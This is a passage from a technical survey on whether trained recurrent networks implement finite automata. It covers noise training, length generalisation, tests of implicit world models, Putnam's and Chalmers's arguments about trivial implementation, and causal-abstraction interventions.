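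If a decoder only partly succeeds, the network may have lost a distinction, or the hidden state may contain it in a form the decoder can't read. Michalenko and colleagues favour the first explanation because even a very large nonlinear decoder never fitted its training data perfectly. To test this directly, we can take a string that leads to each of two merged states, append a suffix that tells the states apart, and run the network on both. If the hidden states are the same, the network must get one of the strings wrong.

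Perfect decoding on short strings also isn't enough to show that a network implements the automaton. On strings of up to ten bits, cos(πh) gives the correct parity for every state of the drifting counter, while a linear decoder does little better than chance because it can only split the counter's range at one point. We can't predict from either result what happens at thirteen ones.

### Noise, long training and new starting states

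Training can also push a network towards separate, stable regions. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added random noise to the input of the tanh function during training. An input error of 0.5 changes the output by 0.46 near zero, where tanh is steep, but by less than 0.01 when the input is 3. Training with noise therefore favours weights that keep neurons close to −1 or 1. The noise was proportional to the neuron's previous activation, so that neurons the network didn't need could stay near zero.

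In a network with 20 neurons trained on the third Tomita language, only four neurons stayed active. The hidden states formed eight tight clusters, and each letter took all the states in a cluster to the same next cluster. Minimising the resulting eight-state automaton gave the correct five-state one. The training strings had at most 100 letters, but the networks made no errors on strings of a million. Ordinary LSTMs began to fail at about 300,000 letters on this language, and much earlier on the language of strings that begin with b and end with a, which requires the network to remember the first letter.

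Oliva and Lago-Fernández also ran the push test. They started a network in each cluster, added random errors to the hidden state, and fed in every string of five letters. Within a few steps the hidden states had returned to the centres of the correct clusters. This comes close to checking the region condition, though only for a sample of hidden states. The result also fits Casey's theorem about networks with bounded noise.

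Noise may not be necessary. In 1994, Manolios and Fanelli reported in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that networks can become true finite automata if they train long enough, because their hidden states settle on attractors. They also saw two main stages of learning, as van Rossem and Saxe did three decades later.

But longer training does not always help. One of the two networks that failed on infinite words had perfect accuracy on strings of length 512 early in training and later fell to 50%. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) reports a similar effect in a Mamba-2 language model, which failed beyond its training length only after training on a large amount of text.

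They attribute this to long inputs producing hidden states that never occurred in training. In one Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the hidden state's values was almost twice as large after 8,192 tokens as after 2,048, which resembles the drifting counter. As a remedy, similar to the third test, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training from new starting states, such as random noise or the final hidden state of a different text. With 500 extra steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on about 2,000 tokens kept working on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. They measured how well the models predict text, so the result shows that the predictions stay stable but not that the models follow any particular automaton.

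### Correct next symbols with the wrong states

Language models learn to predict the next symbol, but they may not do this as well as possible even for simple automata. In *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2022) compared LSTMs and two simpler kinds of model with the best possible predictors for many small probabilistic automata. Even after optimisation, the models tended to fall about 5% short.

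A common test checks whether the model's most likely next symbol is legal. This test can be useless for parity. Suppose each string must contain an even number of ones and finish with an end marker. Both 0 and 1 are legal after every prefix, while the end marker is legal only if the number of ones so far is even. A network that has no memory and always predicts 0 therefore passes the test.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model generates exactly the right language if and only if it allows exactly the legal next symbols after every valid string. Getting the next symbols nearly right guarantees much less, so they test longer continuations. If two strings lead to the same automaton state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.

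Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. This test uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for recurrent networks. "Same continuations" in the table means the share of cases in which the model allowed the same continuations after two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. For the last column, they replaced 10% of the model's turns with random legal ones.

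| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded correctly | Same continuations | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| shortest paths with varied distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. For the model trained on random walks, a linear decoder found the current intersection 99% of the time, but half of the pairs of routes failed the test. That model coped well with detours, and 74% of its routes were still valid when 75% of the turns were random.

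*Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (2025) turns the same idea into a definition with tolerances. A language model matches an automaton if the model's behaviour differs by at most ε after prefixes that lead the automaton to the same state, and by at least δ after prefixes that lead it to different states.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models, including recurrent networks, on walks along a line with five positions, where each symbol means left, right or stay. The only illegal moves are those past either end. Every model's top prediction was always legal. The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the models further on a few labelled walks, and checked whether they gave the same label to other walks ending at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the plain recurrent network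 scored 0.574, the LSTM 0.782 and the transformer 0.483. The models tended to confuse positions with the same legal moves, such as the three in the middle.

A network with redundant states can follow its automaton perfectly and still score low on this test, because it may treat equivalent states differently when it learns something new. For example, the rotating point implements parity, and two of its states, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), stand for "even". Suppose we train a new readout on just two examples, "even" at (1, 0) and "odd" at (0, 1). The readout a − b, with positive values for "even", fits both examples but labels (−1, 0) as "odd".

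## Can any network be read as any automaton?

A state map has to satisfy the transition equation, but its definition doesn't limit how complicated it can be. If a complicated enough map always exists, every network implements every automaton, and we learn nothing about a network by saying that it implements a particular one. Philosophers raised the same objection earlier about the claim that a rock implements an automaton.

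### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in the appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. The argument threatens the popular theory that anything that implements the right automaton has a mind, because if Putnam is right, the theory implies that a rock has a mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument in detail. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton without input that alternates between two states, A and B. (The parity automaton does this when it reads only ones.)

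1. *The rock never repeats itself.* Radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it, so its complete physical state is different at every moment.
2. *Each minute has its own region.* Let s₁ be the set of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. By the first premise, these sets do not overlap.
3. *We may combine regions.* Let a be the union of s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇, and let b be the union of s₂, s₄ and s₆.
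4. *The sequences match.* If a stands for A and b for B, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.
5. *Each state causes the next.* Given the rock's state and the influences on it from outside, the laws of physics determine what follows.

Grouping the seven sets differently gives any other automaton without input.

Chalmers allows the strange regions, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones, but he objects that the transitions must also hold in circumstances that did not occur. Whenever the rock is in a, however it got there, it must move to b. But if its surroundings had been slightly different, the rock could have ended up outside all seven sets. Premise 5 hides this by taking the outside influences during the next minute as given. The automaton may also have states it does not visit in these seven minutes, and nothing in the rock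 corresponds to them. Putnam has matched only a *trace*, the sequence of states in a single run.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers with the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running one program. For a network, a trace is like a list of the transitions that occurred on sample strings, and such a list was not enough to show that the capped unit computes parity. The transition equation already meets Chalmers's demand because it covers every hidden state in X′ and every input.

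### Chalmers's concession

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose the object contains a *clock*, a part that reliably runs through a fixed sequence of states, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position it is set to. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and other dial positions provide physical states for the automaton states that the run never visits. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without input. Chalmers accepts this result because automata without input have so little structure. From any state, such an automaton can only follow a single path that ends in a cycle.

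Inputs make the labelling harder, because each state needs the right successor for every letter. A system that records all its inputs avoids this problem, because each input history leads to a different physical state. We can label that state with the automaton state that the same history leads to. These labels follow the automaton's table for every letter, including letters that never arrived. So any system with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every automaton that has the same outputs.

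Chalmers gives the example of a device that always outputs 0. If we add a dial and a recorder, the device implements an automaton that laboriously tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. He finds this counterintuitive, but writes that "we are stuck with it".

### A memory that stores every input

A recurrent network can record all its inputs in a single number, as the base-4 unit does. A similar unit starts at ½ and reads bits u with the update

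x′ = x/3 + 2u/3.

In base 3, the network's state has a 2 for each 1 in the input and a 0 for each 0, with the latest bit first. An endless row of 1s follows these digits, because the state starts at ½, which is 0.111… in base 3. For example, the string 011 gives 0.220111…, or about 0.907. The first 1 marks the end of the input digits, so even the strings 0 and 00 give different numbers.

Each of these numbers is also isolated, since a state reached after t bits is more than 3⁻ᵗ/6 from every other reachable state. Any labelling of the reachable states is therefore continuous, including the one that labels each state with the parity of its history. This labelling satisfies the transition equation, because reading another bit adds that bit to the history. The unit therefore homomorphically represents the parity automaton.

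The same reasoning applies to every automaton over bits. If some of its states cannot be reached from the initial state, we can add more starting values between ⅓ and ⅔, such as 0.4. These values serve the same purpose as Chalmers's dial.

Here the state map does all the computation. If the unit reads only ones, the problem is easy to see.

| Ones read | State | Parity | Distance from previous state |
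|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | even | |
| 1 | 5/6 | odd | 1/3 |
| 2 | 17/18 | even | 1/9 |
| 3 | 53/54 | odd | 1/27 |
| 4 | 161/162 | even | 1/81 |

The states converge to 1 while the parity keeps alternating, so the margin is zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the state rounds to 1 after about 16 ones in the input, and the labels can no longer distinguish even parity from odd.

### Restrictions on the state map

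We can try to exclude this map by requiring more than continuity. The table shows which automata over bits the memory still represents under each restriction.

| Restriction on the state map | Automata that the memory represents |
|---|---|
| continuous on the reachable states | all |
| the region for each automaton state contains an interval | all |
| positive margin | those whose state depends only on the last k bits, for some k |
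| also continuous at limit points | the same |
| finitely many cut-off points | the same and some others, but not parity |

Requiring each state's region to have an interior excludes nothing. If the memory starts anywhere between ⅓ and ⅔ instead of at exactly ½, we can still read the whole history from its digits. Each history has its own open interval, and each new bit maps one such interval into another. The region for "even" is the union of the intervals for all histories with an even number of ones. Together, the intervals fill the line from 0 to 1 except for a set of total length zero. But the interval for a history of t bits is only 3⁻ᵗ/3 long, so any fixed amount of noise can push the memory out of its interval once the history is long enough. The requirement is useful only if it also sets a minimum size for the interior, as in Casey's theorem.

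With a positive margin, the memory can represent exactly the *definite* automata, whose state depends only on the last k bits of input for some fixed k. As in the base-4 unit, histories that end in the same k bits give nearby states, so for large enough k the margin forces them to share a label. The flip-flop is not definite, because of its *read* command. If 1 is *set* and 0 is *read*, the histories 00…0 and 100…0 need different labels, but both states approach 0 as the number of zeros grows.

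A margin is a restriction only if the hidden states are bounded. The unit h′ = 2h + u, started at 1, also stores every bit, but its states are whole numbers. Different states are therefore at least 1 apart, so the unit represents every automaton over bits with a margin of at least 1.

For bounded hidden states, this restriction is equivalent to a positive margin. If the map is continuous on a set that contains all its limit points, the regions are compact and have gaps between them. Conversely, if there is a margin, all states close enough to a limit point have the same label, and the limit point can take that label. The table of ones fails the restriction because its limit point, 1, would have to be labeled both even and odd.

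We could also limit the complexity of the labelling by requiring that finitely many cut-off points between 0 and 1 separate the labels. Parity doesn't meet this requirement, because the label changes at every step through the increasing states in the table. Even for strings of up to ten bits, it changes 1,364 times.

This restriction allows some automata that are not definite. One example is a counter with the levels low, middle and high that starts at middle. A 1 moves it up one level and a 0 moves it down one level, except that it stays put when it can go no further. Cut-offs at ¼ and ¾ give the correct level for strings of every length. Reading a 1 takes ¼ to ¾, so it takes any state below ¼ into the middle range and any state above ¼ into the high range. Reading a 0 takes ¾ to ¼, so it takes any state above ¾ into the middle range and any state below ¾ into the low range. The margin is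 zero, because alternating ones and zeros bring "low" and "middle" states arbitrarily close to ¼ from either side. The automata that this restriction allows are all star-free, because repeating any string moves the memory's state steadily towards a limit, so the state crosses only finitely many cut-offs.

### Networks with small weights

The memory is an extreme case of a *contractive* network, whose update brings any two hidden states closer together by at least a fixed factor when both receive the same input. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiño, 2003) shows that networks with small enough weights are contractive and behave like definite automata. Suppose each step multiplies distances by at most 0.9, the hidden states are never more than 2 apart, and the margin is 0.5. Then only the last 14 letters can matter, because 2 × 0.9¹⁴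 is about 0.46. Definite automata also recognise exactly the languages that recurrent networks can recognise under Gaussian noise.

This limit does not apply to the flip-flop tanh(2h + u), because its weight of 2 stretches distances near 0. *Reservoir* networks, which keep their random recurrent weights and train only the readout, often have to be contractive. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) points out that such networks cannot implement every finite automaton, although recurrent networks in general can.

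Hammer and Tiño prove that contractive networks with a fixed contraction factor can have a PAC guarantee that holds for any distribution of strings. Recurrent networks in general have no such guarantee if their precision is unlimited.

### Clusters before training

Training usually starts from small random weights, so a new network already behaves like a definite automaton. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, used this to question the early evidence for automata in trained networks. Cleeremans and colleagues had found that the hidden states of their trained network formed groups that matched the nodes of a grammar. Kolen ran an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights on every string of up to eight letters from the same grammar. Its hidden states also formed groups that matched the nodes.

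Each letter maps the whole space of hidden states into a smaller region, and the previous letter determines the position within that region. Hidden states therefore cluster by the most recent letters, much as the first base-3 digits of the memory do. In this grammar the last two letters determine the node, so the clusters match the nodes without any learning. Kolen concludes that training may change only the readout, which can give the existing clusters whatever labels the task requires.

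Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková show that even an untrained network's clusters are meaningful, because they correspond to the contexts of a Markov model, which predicts the next letter from the last few. They recommend extracting such a model before training and comparing the trained network with it. Clusters that match a definite automaton are therefore weak evidence of learning. Parity and the flip-flop are better tests, because a contractive network cannot represent either with a positive margin.

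### The observers' paradox

Changing how we observe a system can change how complex it appears. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argue that neither the number of states nor the complexity class of a description is an objective property of the system it describes.

Kolen illustrates this with a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. A line divides the circle into a right half and a left half, and an observer records which half the point is in, r or l, at regular intervals. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The "sentences" produced at all possible speeds form a language that is context-free but not regular, because a machine needs unlimited memory, such as a stack, to compare the lengths of the runs. If the observer instead divides the circle into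 three parts, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length. The resulting language is context-sensitive, a larger class, and a machine with a single stack cannot recognise it.

This shows less about any particular network than it seems to. At a fixed speed, the point produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three. A finite set of sentences is always regular, so the higher complexity comes from combining infinitely many speeds. The two halves also do not generally give a state map, because a point in the right half may be in either half at the next observation, and the transition equation excludes such divisions. The paradox remains only in that a system can have several correct state maps, as the rotating point that counts modulo four did. Chalmers also accepts this but denies that it makes implementation trivial, because few systems implement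 any given complex automaton. Shagrir argues that it still undermines the theory that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind.

### Requiring separate parts

Chalmers's own remedy for the recording problem is the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of components. A system that implements one must have a separate physical part for each component, and its transitions must match the automaton's for every combination of component values, including those that no run produces.

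This rules out simple recordings of the input. Suppose we write the number of ones modulo four as two binary digits. Two copies of the memory each store the whole input, and we label the first copy with the low digit and the second with the high digit. The labels are right on every ordinary run. If we put the first copy in its state after the empty string and the second in its state after the string 1, both digits are 0, so a further 1 should give a count of one. But the second copy then stores the string 11, which contains two ones, so its high digit is 1. The low digit is also 1, so the labels give a count of three.

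A recording can pass this test only if every part stores the previous contents of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers is satisfied that no realistic system could do this, but he would prefer a definition that excludes it in principle.

### Swapping parts of a hidden state

*Causal abstraction* turns a similar idea into an experimental method. Researchers run a network on one input and replace part of its internal state with the value that part has on another input. They then check whether the output changes as it would if they had replaced the matching variable in an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose defining implementation as this kind of match. Like the transition equation, this definition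 requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Swapping a recurrent network's whole hidden state tests only its outputs. If we insert the hidden state that follows a string v and then feed in z, the network does exactly what it does on vz, so a network that is right on every string passes every such swap. Only partial swaps, like the one with the two memories, can reveal more.

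The relevant parts of a network can be combinations of neurons rather than individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm first checks each pair and then compares the results. The researchers could not match these intermediate results to separate groups of neurons, but they found a match when they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each variable corresponded to a combination of neurons.

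### Any algorithm in any network

If we allow rotations, we have to decide which other changes of coordinates to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit at all, the test becomes trivial. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, as finite strings are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
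- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Each layer then has a change of coordinates under which every permitted swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Swaps may only insert values that come from actual inputs or from other such swaps. Under the second assumption, every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. The change of coordinates can therefore compute any variable of the algorithm, and the spare neuron stores what the later layers need to produce the right output.

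The theorem covers networks without loops. If we treated each time step of a recurrent network as a layer, the state map could differ at every step, but a homomorphic representation must use the same map throughout. The base-3 memory shows that even a single map can be trivial. At fixed precision, the second assumption fails for long enough strings, because there are more strings than hidden states.

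In experiments, flexible maps succeeded even where the theorem does not apply. For the task with two pairs of objects, they passed more than 80% of swaps in networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Flexible maps scored essentially perfectly on untrained models of every size. Linear maps scored close to perfectly only after training, roughly when the model had learned the task.

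Not every algorithm was easy to find. An algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest in a single step stayed near 50% under all the maps. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it.

### Replies to the triviality result

Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, and they largely accept it. They agree that such a network implements every such algorithm, because the map does let us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they say that not every true claim of this kind explains something. A good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs and after further training, and an artificial map is unlikely to help with either. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a map trained on sentences with some names failed on sentences with other names. The maps did generalise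 to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set may not reveal this failure.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, but this can exclude real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a length, which no linear map can separate. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also link unrelated features into a false causal pathway, such as one in which a subject's gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Using only rotations reduced this risk but failed on harder tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all matching interventions, that may not show which part of the network represents which variable.

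Requiring the labels to generalise does separate the base-3 memory from a unit that computes parity. Suppose we know the correct label for every state that the memory reaches on strings of up to ten bits, and give each new state the label of the nearest known one. On strings of eleven bits, these labels are right exactly half the time, because the nearest known state belongs to the same string without its first bit. With the unit hₜ = (1 − 2uₜ)hₜ₋₁, two labelled states are enough for strings of every length.
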